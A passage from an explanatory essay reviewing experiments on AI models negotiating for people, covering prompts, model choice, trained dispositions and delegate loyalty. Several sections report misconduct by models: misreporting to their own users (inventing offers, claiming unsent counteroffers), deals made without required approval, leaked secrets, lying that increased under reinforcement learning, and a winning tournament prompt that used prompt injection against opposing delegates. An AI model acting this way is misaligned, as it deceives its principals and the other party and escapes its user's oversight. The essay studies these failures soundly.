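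Some employees wanted a gentle delegate, including one who didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggression, then estimated what difference it made:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | 5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
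| Price a seller receives, allowing for the prices she stated | $0.95 higher | 0.275 |
| Price a buyer pays | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the instructions made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, none of these effects is significant.

Before the adjustment for stated prices, aggressive sellers seemed to do better, receiving roughly $6 more per item. But they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the gap. An asking price is itself an instruction, so some of their toughness may have affected the result through the price they named. They may also have owned more valuable items, which would raise both asking and selling prices.

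These estimates are too imprecise to show that aggressive instructions had no effect. The 95% ranges implied by the p-values run from a loss of about $0.80 to a gain of $2.70 for sellers, and from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of $4.50 for buyers. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers $3 per item without the experiment detecting it. Each employee's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could measure their effect only by comparing different people. It could measure the model's effect more precisely because many people had Opus in one market and Haiku in another.

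The models could follow instructions. An employee named Rowan asked for a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his delegate kept this up throughout. In one negotiation, it tried to buy a folding bike that the other delegate had priced at around $75. It offered $55, with many sighs about the dusty trail, and accepted $65 when the other delegate proposed splitting the difference. Pass-through was nearly complete for how Rowan's delegate talked, but this is little evidence of whether the same instruction changed what he paid.

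### What a better model is worth

The choice of model had a clearer effect. Employees made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Their items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

Opus got better prices too. Anthropic found 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. An analysis of all 782 deals in the four markets, which allowed for the model on each side, found that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates include only completed deals and may overstate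 the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

If the seller's and buyer's advantages simply add up, an item that sells for $12 between two Haiku delegates would have these prices under the other pairings:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | $12.00 | $9.55 |
| **Opus sells** | $14.68 | $12.23 |

The price advantage almost disappears when both sides have Opus. Suppose Opus costs $1 more per deal than Haiku. Each side would pay for it whatever the other side did, because the advantage is worth more than $2. But once both have paid, the seller is 77 cents worse off than if both had used Haiku, and the buyer is $1.23 worse off. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Ashenfelter and colleagues found when both sides of a dispute hired lawyers. Opus's extra deals could make up for the cost if they created new sales and didn't just take customers from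 people with Haiku.

The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model was responsible for which bundle of goods, 17 of them ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku one.

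That could easily be chance, but the test was weak, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be significant. The bundles also contained different goods, so someone who liked what Haiku had bought might reasonably have overlooked a few dollars. These employees could compare the results of four markets, whereas a person in an ordinary market sees only one price and has even less chance of finding out that another model would have got a better one.

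### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and sent a delegate to trade for something they would enjoy.

Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the delegate understood their taste. The delegate and its person agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical delegate put about 27 pairs in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

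Anthropic considers this rate of agreement surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it limits what a tough delegate can achieve. If the rate were the same for every pair of books, a delegate that traded one book for another it ranked higher would leave its person with a worse book 39% of the time, though the delegate is probably right more often about books it ranks far apart. Harder haggling might win more of these trades without making them better for the person. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the delegates lacked information about people, and less because of how they traded.

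Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal because the experimenters varied the instructions themselves instead of relying on what the employees had asked for.

The instructions had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news item summarising a *Financial Times* report, delegates told to be ruthless had a slight advantage. This may be partly because their opponents were willing to give way, as some of the more cooperative delegates knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with a book. An employee might approve of such generosity in an office book swap, but probably not when selling a house.

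### Instructions written for a bonus

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied people who had more reason to write their instructions carefully. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for a model that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry with other participants' models. A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000.

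Each participant wrote instructions for both roles. Their bonus was the average surplus that their two delegates won, divided by 1,000, so someone whose delegates always settled at $20,000 would earn $2. Before submitting their instructions, participants could test them in simulated negotiations as many times as they liked. A comparison group bargained over the same car in person, each as either buyer or seller.

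The bonus gave every participant the same goal. In Project Deal, one person might accept a low price to clear out a cupboard or please a colleague. Here such differences in taste shouldn't affect the price. If the instructions had no effect either, the results would vary only because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

Imas and colleagues matched each delegate with many opponents and found that its results depended on who had written its instructions. Participants' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, explained 63%. The second figure suggests that much of what a principal writes carries through to the results, although embeddings contain so many numbers that they can fit some of the variation by chance.

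The models had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, so a person's characteristics could affect the outcome only through what she wrote. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that gender and personality both helped predict results, sometimes in the opposite direction from the negotiations between people. A trait that helps someone negotiate in person can therefore hurt her results when she writes instructions for a model.

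Outcomes were, if anything, more spread out when people delegated to a model than when they bargained for themselves, even though the same model bargained for everyone. Imas and colleagues attribute part of this to differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct a model so that it pursues one's goal. Like unequal access to better models, these differences could make bargaining less equal, but they would remain even if everyone had the same model.

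They also describe a "specification hazard": a model fills the gaps in its instructions according to an objective its user can't inspect, and she can't correct this with a pay scheme as she might with a broker.

### A tournament of prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) compared far more prompts in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries, many through negotiation courses, to write instructions for negotiating models. They tested the prompts against each other in about 120,000 negotiations, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

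Participants first practised on negotiations over a used lamp and a used table, and received feedback. They then had five days to refine their prompts, with a practice landlord-tenant scenario. The final round covered the sale of a chair, a landlord-tenant negotiation, and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so the delegates could create value by trading concessions as well as compete over it. Because participants didn't know all the scenarios in advance, they had to describe a general way of bargaining rather than rely on a single well-chosen price.

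Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm prompts emphasised friendliness and understanding the other side, while dominant ones emphasised assertiveness and self-interest. These traits predicted different parts of the outcome:

| | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant difference |
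| Own points across all multi-issue negotiations | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Joint value when there was a deal | No significant difference | Lower |

Warm delegates did better overall in the multi-issue negotiations because they failed to reach a deal less often, even though they got worse terms when they did agree. For example, suppose a warm delegate in the running example closes 90% of sales and wins an average of 27 from each, while a cold one closes 70% and wins 32. The warm delegate earns an average of 24.3 per negotiation and the cold one 22.4.

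These are correlations between the prompts people wrote and the results they got. A person who asks for warmth may also write a clearer prompt, and the clarity could explain the better results. But the wording as a whole clearly mattered. When Vaccaro and colleagues simulated competitions from the preliminary results, the same prompt usually won at least 95% of the time once each prompt had 100 to 200 negotiations. That would be very unlikely if all the prompts were equally good.

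The most successful prompts also gave instructions that went beyond tone. The one with the best overall results told the model to prepare in detail before making an offer. The model had to rank its goals, decide how much each issue was worth, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side wanted and then choose a strategy, all while keeping this analysis from its opponent. With this prompt, it reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

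Agents using another prompt, Inject+Voss, claimed more value than those using any other. They used prompt injection, text that the opposing model treats as an instruction, to get opponents to reveal what they would accept. Whenever opponents then offered less, the agents asked how they were supposed to do that, a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss. Opposing models gave them some of the worst ratings in the tournament.

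High pass-through can thus be a weakness, because a model that follows any instruction it reads may also follow the other side's. Its principal then loses more than she would with a model that was harder to steer. A seller needs a delegate that follows her instructions and ignores the buyer's.

### Why the results disagree

In Anthropic's two markets, the instructions had little effect on the terms, and the model mattered more. In *Agentic Interactions*, it mattered a great deal who wrote the instructions, while Imas and colleagues found that better models made "not much of a difference". The tournament used only one model, so it can't show whether models or prompts matter more, but it supports the view that prompts matter. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding on aggressive instructions is somewhat in tension with that of Imas and colleagues.

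The two studies disagree partly because they define an instruction differently. Anthropic's estimate for sellers controls for the prices they had stated and measures the additional effect of aggression. Imas and colleagues count everything in the text. Both results could be right if sellers make their delegates tougher mainly by naming higher prices.

But this can't be the whole explanation. *Agentic Interactions* gave participants examples that presented a strict minimum or maximum price as bad prompting and a description of the strategy and overall goals as good prompting. The tournament's participants also had to rely largely on strategy and tone, and their prompts still produced different results. Style can evidently affect a bargain, at least when the prompt describes it in detail.

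The amount of detail in the instructions probably explains much of the difference between the studies. A participant in Project Deal might say one sentence about haggling in an interview mostly about the things he had at home. Participants in the other two studies wrote a full strategy and could discard whatever didn't work in practice. Suppose each extra point of toughness in a prompt raises the price by 50 cents. If the prompts in one study differ by up to 40 points, toughness can move the price by up to $20. If they differ by up to 4 points in another, it can move the price by only $2, which might be too little to detect. In that case, only the first study would show an effect of instructions, even though each point changes the price by the same amount in both.

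The same reasoning applies to models. Opus was Anthropic's most capable model and Haiku its smallest, so comparing them is likely to show a large difference. With two models of similar ability, the choice of model might have mattered less than the choice of prompt. The claim that the model matters more than the instructions therefore depends on which models and instructions the experimenters chose.

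Project Swap is the main evidence that short interviews don't explain everything, because Anthropic set the instructions itself in the reruns and the model still mattered more than the instructions. But an order to be ruthless is different from a strategy that someone has tested and improved. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to give the same model both kinds of instruction.

Incentives could explain why people wrote better prompts in some studies than in others. Imas and colleagues paid participants for surplus, and Vaccaro and colleagues offered prizes. Employees in Project Deal could keep what they gained, but they were trading cheap goods with colleagues, and some cared more about being nice. Incentives don't explain why the people who asked for aggression got so little from it, because a bonus changes what a person writes but has no direct effect on how a model responds.

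The models also came from different generations. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried, so their tournament may show more pass-through than a typical model would. A more capable model might also find a sensible price however its user told it to behave, and be less swayed by an opponent's lowball offer. That would fit Anthropic's results. But *Agentic Interactions* was already circulating in December 2025, when Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) linked to it, so its original results can't come from models much newer than those in Project Deal. Its finding that better models made little difference also counts against a simple trend. Settling this would require giving the same prompts to several generations of models in the same negotiation, which no study here did.

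The form of the market may also matter. The two Camry negotiators could bargain only with each other, and any price in a $4,000 range was better for both than no deal. In Project Deal, a delegate that met an aggressive seller could look for something else to buy. Bester and Sákovics found that easier search reduces the gains from sending a committed delegate, and the same could be true of an aggressive one. Project Deal still left some room to bargain, though, since Opus got better prices.

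The evidence that instructions change what a model achieves is thus strongest for detailed, tested instructions and much weaker for a bare order to be tough. A seller who wants a stubborn delegate could give the model a firm minimum price, which leaves less to interpretation than the word "tough" does. The model could then lose her a sale, as any tough delegate could.

If the choice of model matters more than the prompt, choosing the model could become the main strategic decision. But a more capable delegate isn't necessarily more stubborn. Schelling's delegate gets a better price because he is willing to lose the deal, whereas in Project Deal, Opus got better prices and also made more deals.

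## What a model's training brings to the bargain

A seller who uses a language model to bargain writes its prompt, but the model's developer has already determined much of how it bargains. A trained disposition is a bargaining tendency that comes from a model's training rather than its principal's instructions. For example, a model may make modest demands or drift towards an even split without either party asking it to.

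This tendency comes from the model's developer, who isn't a party to the sale and may have produced it by accident while training the model for something else. Unlike a mandate, it isn't chosen by the seller, and unlike a broker's hurry to earn his commission, it doesn't benefit the delegate.

A model's disposition can still work like a commitment, because the seller usually can't retrain the model. If a buyer tests the same model and finds that it reliably refuses low offers, he has reason to open with a higher one. The commitment is weak, though, because the seller can switch to a model that is more willing to accept low offers.

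### The same model on both sides

If the seller and the buyer hire human brokers, they will usually get two people with different habits. If they use the same model, one developer has shaped both delegates. The effect depends on whether the model has the same tendency in both roles. Here are some possibilities when the price is the midpoint between the values that the two delegates act on:

| Model's tendency | Seller's delegate acts on | Buyer's delegate acts on | Price |
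|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Soft in both roles | 30 | 110 | 70 |
| Tough in both roles | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Very tough in both roles | 75 | 65 | No deal |
| Favours buyers | 30 | 90 | 60 |

When both delegates are soft, the effects cancel out, but a soft delegate would lose the seller 5 against a buyer who bargained for himself. The effects also cancel out when both delegates are tough, unless each shifts its limit by more than half the surplus, in which case every sale fails.

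A model's tendency to favour buyers moves 10 from the seller to the buyer in every sale, and neither principal would discover this by comparing results with someone who used the same model. The bias doesn't cancel out across a market, because a widely used model repeats it everywhere. Human brokers also make mistakes, but different brokers make different ones, so their errors partly average out.

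### Models against an equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether real models have such tendencies. In their game, a supplier makes a product for 30 a unit and a retailer sells it for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier considers the two equally likely. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The best order is 80 units if demand is high, with an expected joint profit of about 2,160, and 40 units if it is low, with an expected joint profit of about 960. A retailer with high demand therefore has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

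The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal, as in Rubinstein's model. The models knew all the figures except that the supplier's model didn't know the demand. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In 2,160 of these, each model played against itself under standard conditions:

| | Equilibrium | Flagship models | Mid-tier models | Baseline models |
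|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| Share of surplus realised, ignoring delay | 100% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Share of surplus realised, counting delay | 96.4% | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| Loss-making contracts accepted | – | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |

Better models found better quantities but took longer. Liang and Xu conclude that capability governs how much value the models create, but this is true only if delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal. When it does, the flagships lose their advantage. Delay probably should count for little, though, because a round between two models takes seconds. The game's heavy discounts for delay make sense only if something slow, such as a manager's approval, has to happen between offers. Liang and Xu themselves treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

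The loss-making contracts are a more practical worry, because the prompts told the models to reject them. A weak model might accept 60 units for 2,460, or 41 each, because that looks attractive next to a retail price of 60. But a retailer with low demand expects to sell only about 40 units and would lose about 65. A few lines of ordinary software could check each contract for an expected loss before the model signs.

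The split of the surplus depended on which company made the model. When a model played itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. In the running example, those shares would mean prices of 76, 70 and 58. If both sides know the demand, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer about 43% on average across the experiment's four combinations of patience. The retailer's private information could raise that somewhat, but 70% is far higher.

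These differences can't come from one side having a smarter delegate, since both sides used the same model. They persisted when Liang and Xu removed the discounting, and again when they allowed only numerical offers, although some models' results changed a lot. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without free text. The buyer's and seller's prompts also differed slightly, so each model's tilt might change under other prompts.

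When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, changing which one was the seller shifted the split of value by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's model kept 67% of the value as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen's flagship was nearly as good as the others at finding efficient contracts, but it kept only 27% of the value as a seller.

The experiment also found that each side's announced patience, a number stated in the prompt, accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. A firm writing a prompt can choose that number regardless of how patient it really is. This supports the earlier suggestion that models follow a number more reliably than a style. But both models knew both numbers, so the announcement worked like a visible mandate. A supplier would have little reason to believe a retailer who only claimed to be patient.

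### Training a model to win

Liang and Xu studied existing models without training them further. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports what happens when researchers train a model specifically to bargain for money.

The researchers first tested five untrained models on sales of groceries such as rice and soap. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they hadn't agreed after six rounds, they got nothing.

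When only one side knew the other's limit, that side did worse with all five models, although in theory it should do better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 29% of the surplus. In the running example, a seller who knew that the buyer would pay 100 would have sold for about 57. The uninformed side tended to start from an ambitious number, and the informed side moved towards it.

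The informed models also tried to mislead, but they gained nothing by it. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which works in these steps:

1. The model plays the same sale 16 times.
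2. Each attempt earns a reward equal to the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.
3. The software ranks the 16 attempts by reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that choices from the higher-ranked attempts become more likely.

In some runs they trained only the buyer or only the seller, against an untrained copy. In others, one model learned both roles by playing itself. They used two versions of the training algorithm, GRPO and CISPO.

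| Role trained | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in the trained model's honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | 45% lower | −0.35 |
| Seller only | 35% higher (GRPO), 47% higher (CISPO) | Up to −0.72 |
| Both, when neither side knows the other's limit | 15% higher (GRPO), 23% higher (CISPO) | Seller: −0.24 (GRPO), −0.43 (CISPO) |

A 45% change on a surplus of 60 is 27. The CISPO-trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. This shows how far a trained delegate can exploit a weak opponent, but a better buyer would have refused, and the flagship models Liang and Xu tested never accepted such a contract.

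When the same model learned both roles, the price tilted towards the seller and more negotiations failed. Every deal in this game realises the whole surplus, so total welfare falls only when deals fail. The loss reached 14% of the surplus in sales where only one side knew the other's limit. In one such condition, where the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%.

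Toughness is a likely reason. The reward counts only the trained role's own share, so it doesn't discourage demands that hurt the other side more than they help the trained role. Toughness loses deals in Rasmusen's model for the same reason.

The ranking step could make this worse. Suppose a safe approach always wins half the surplus, while a tough one wins 55% four times in five and nothing otherwise. The tough approach earns 44% on average, less than the safe one's 50%. But it ranks higher in four comparisons out of five, and a lost sale counts as only one bad rank, however much money it costs. A model trained on ranks could therefore become tougher than its principal would want.

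### Objective and skill

The untrained models varied widely in bargaining ability, but their honesty scores didn't fall consistently as ability rose, so these results don't show that better bargainers are more dishonest. For example, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had about the same honesty score.

Training a single model to earn money made it less honest. Its size never changed, which suggests that the objective was the cause, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the trained model had also practised bargaining far more than the original. A cleaner experiment would give two copies the same practice, rewarding one for its own share and the other for the joint surplus. If both became less honest, practice would be the more likely cause.

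A much broader comparison also suggests that skill and disposition vary separately. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, collecting 826,990 decisions. The models performed similarly at coordinating and at reasoning about what others would do, but their cooperation rates in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

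Part of that gap may come from the study's design. The nine frontier models, including Opus, faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once each. The other 16 also played one another, so they met less cooperative opponents. But when an opponent had just cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1%, a difference that is hard to explain by their different opponents.

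Cooperation also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These comparisons are fairer because all of these models faced the same kinds of opponent. A user who accepts a routine upgrade may get a delegate that behaves quite differently, even if she keeps the same prompt.

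The final round of a repeated game is the most relevant to a sale between strangers, because neither side can punish the other afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

But how often the models cooperated in these games had no clear relation to how much they demanded in bargaining games, where their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the money. A seller who wants a tough negotiator therefore has little reason to rule out a model because it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma.

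### When the user is there

A model's disposition can also depend on who else is in the conversation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared models that received their principal's preferences in the prompt with models that could consult a user during the talks and needed the user's consent to the final deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, using the same model on both sides. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

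| | No user | Active user | User who only says something like "I'll leave it to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payout | – | +13.7% | −0.3% |
| Model misbehaves towards the other side | 2.6% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Model misbehaves towards its own user | – | 14.3% | 8.6% |

With an active user, the models usually started with more extreme offers and conceded in smaller steps. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One user described a figure as a target and told the model not to invent a stricter limit. The model still used Schelling's tactic and told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

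The extra money probably came from the user's advice, since it disappeared when the user had nothing to say. A chat before the talks, with no useful help afterwards, produced about half the gain. Real users may give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra does. The gains were largest in games over a single sum of money, and there was no significant gain in two games where the parties could profit by trading different items, so the user seems to have helped the model more with winning a larger share than with finding better deals.

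The misbehaviour is harder to explain. Models told users about offers that nobody had made, or claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they hadn't. Rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this could be confusion rather than deceit, because a model acting for a user has to keep track of two conversations. Pan and colleagues found that longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side.

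None of the misbehaviour was associated with higher payouts, so a developer could try to train it away without much fear of making the model a worse negotiator.

### Loyalty, secrecy and consent

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns the law's existing standards for human agents into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The test checks five duties: to keep within the principal's limit, to act only with her authority, to keep her secrets, to be truthful, and to make a proper effort. The main score, "faithful success", requires the right outcome and no breach of the first three duties.

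The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, such as refund disputes and bicycle sales. The model has a limit set by its principal, and often a range of offers for which it must first ask her. In 30% of situations, she tightens the limit partway through. The opponent follows the same fixed rules for every model. If the model reveals the limit, the opponent offers exactly that and makes no further concessions.

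Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple rule-based program reached 92%. Overall, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach, and even the best model had a breach rate of 18%.

Models were much better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. They agreed to terms beyond the limit in 1–26% of negotiations but revealed the limit in 2–80%. In one dispute over an internet bill, the lowest credit the client would accept was $145. Her model asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the regulator if she got less than $145, and she got $145.

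In 2–23% of negotiations, they also made a deal or shared a document without asking for the required approval. They obeyed prompt injections, such as a demand for a passport number disguised as a compliance check, in 5–57% of cases.

In Liu's test, a principal can lose her entire gain if her limit is revealed. That loss is larger than *Used Car Salesbots?* would suggest, since its untrained models failed to exploit limits they knew. But the buyer that learned to cut the price by 45% of the surplus had trained in sales where it knew the seller's limit. If developers train more models to maximize profit, opponents like Liu's will become more realistic.

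Many of these failures may reflect incompetence rather than a disposition, because the models were fairly small and Liu switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. Within a family of models, larger models tended to be more faithful, but the trend was not significant.

Liu tried some remedies on one model. A software check on binding actions stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages. A longer prompt about loyalty reduced breaches, but it made the model so cautious that the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell too.

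### Who should set the norms?

Developers have to decide how loyal their models should be, if only by default. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) describes one company's attempt to do this. According to NDTV Profit's summary of that report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic calls the rules it is looking for "negotiating norms".

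The questions include how often a model should check with its user and how much it should trust other models. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* adds that Anthropic is considering how insistent its models should be. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

One idea is a signed document that states the user's instructions and the rules the model must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares it to a power of attorney. The document would help the other side confirm that a model has authority to make a deal. But a signature can't show that the model will follow the instructions, and it can't stop the user from signing new ones. If models misreport to their users as often as Pan and colleagues found, more frequent check-ins would also have mixed effects.

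The best argument for restraint is that one developer can supply the agents on both sides of a deal. In the game with tough and honest delegates, a developer who supplied both delegates could make them both honest, raising each principal's expected gain from about 9 to 30. Neither principal could achieve that alone. Like Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyers, a developer also has a reputation to protect, and the developer's is at stake across millions of deals.

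Restraint needn't be expensive for the user, either. Realtid reports that ruthless delegates in Anthropic's Project Swap did only 0.02 better than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the benefit of upgrading from Haiku to Opus. (Restraint could cost much more in a wage negotiation than in a book swap.)

The case for full loyalty starts from the user's expectations. Someone who asks a model to sell her car expects it to work for her, as the law would require of a human agent. If her model is restrained and the buyer uses a tough one from another company, she gains 5 and the buyer gains 55. She may never find out, since participants in Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker model.

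The developer also has no obvious right to decide what is fair. A model can't easily identify which side needs the money more, and an even split between a tenant and a large landlord may not be fair. A developer might also have commercial reasons to favour one side, such as a contract with the landlord. That would create the same kind of agency cost as a broker with a stake in the outcome.

The two positions conflict more over how much to demand than over honesty. A loyal delegate doesn't have to lie, and Liu counts truthfulness among its duties. On current evidence, the user gains nothing when the delegate misleads the other side. A ban on lies and hidden instructions would therefore protect the other side with little harm to the user.

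A rule to seek an even split is harder to defend. Users who could have won more get less, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate what their items are worth, so the rule would cost honest users the most.

But a ban on lies wouldn't prevent all the damage. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the jointly trained model's messages stayed nearly as bland as before, while its offers went past what the other side could accept. Some of that waste may hurt the model's own principal, as the tough approach that averages 44% does. A developer can remove that part by training the model on the principal's actual earnings instead of ranks. The rest could remain even if both delegates were perfectly loyal, because a tough demand can be good for one principal and bad for the two together. Only a restraint that binds both sides' models would remove it, and neither developer can impose one alone when the models come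 from different companies.

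## Model-mediated and direct human bargaining compared

Liang and Xu compared models with a theoretical equilibrium, and most other tests compare models with each other. A seller can't learn from either comparison whether to send a model or haggle in person. An experimenter can answer that question only by including people who bargain without a model under the same conditions.

Even then, a difference in price can have several causes. Suppose the seller would get 70 in person and gets 74 through a model, for these reasons:

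| Cause | Effect on the price |
|---|---|
| Her instructions are more generous than she would have been in person | −4 |
| The model bargains more skilfully than she does | +5 |
| The buyer believes that nobody can talk the model down | +3 |

The gain of 4 combines larger effects that could change separately. If the buyer got an equally skilful model, for example, the 5 might disappear. The seller also saves an afternoon of haggling, which the price doesn't show.

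### People and programs in the same game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and programs play the same trading game, which has three players and these rules:

1. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, a player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip.
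2. The players take turns to propose a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, until each has made three proposals.
3. The other two players decide separately whether to accept. If both do, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.
4. Each player earns the increase in the value of her chips.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people online to play two games each and paid them their earnings from one of the two. They replayed the same starting positions with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a Bayesian program written for this game. The program keeps a list of the values the other players might have and removes any that don't fit what those players accepted or refused. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain and accepts any offer that leaves it better off.

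The table shows surplus as a share of the most that the three players could have gained if a planner had known all their values and left nobody worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o weren't significant. The Bayesian program's lead over people was significant with three or four colours. Both language models date from May 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

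The offers reveal a difference that the totals hide. These are the averages for the game with three colours:

| Proposer | Proposer's gain from accepted offers | Gain the proposer sought in rejected offers | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.9 |

People mostly proposed even swaps. GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it received, and its offers were accepted more often. The Bayesian program asked for much more, and its offers were often refused.

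People and GPT-4o can still end up with the same total because the price of a trade affects only how the two sides divide the gain. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Moving ten red chips from the first player to the second creates a surplus of $7. If the second player pays ten green chips, the first gains $3 and the second $4. If the second pays only five, the first gains $0.50 and the second $6.50, again $7 in total. A generous proposer gives up some of the gain to her trading partner, but if everyone in the group is generous, she gets it back when the others make offers to her.

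A delegate won't always bargain with copies of itself. In a group of people, GPT-4o might give away most of the gains on its own turns and get less back on theirs. The Bayesian program might not score as high with people either, because it assumes that the other players will accept any profitable offer. Its copies do, but responders in the ultimatum experiments often refused offers they thought unfair. These are only predictions, since Qian and colleagues never put people and programs in the same group.

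The design holds the chips, values, rules and information fixed, so it is a good test of how people and models differ as bargainers. But because it replaces all three people with models, it can't show what one person would gain by sending a model to trade with people. It also has no principals. The prompt gave each model the exact value of every chip, whereas a real principal would have to explain what she wants.

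Even with exact values, the models didn't always serve the interests they had been given. The prompt barred them from proposing any swap that would lose them money, but in the two-colour game, Gemini's accepted proposals lost it 31 cents on average.

### Advice, coaching or delegation

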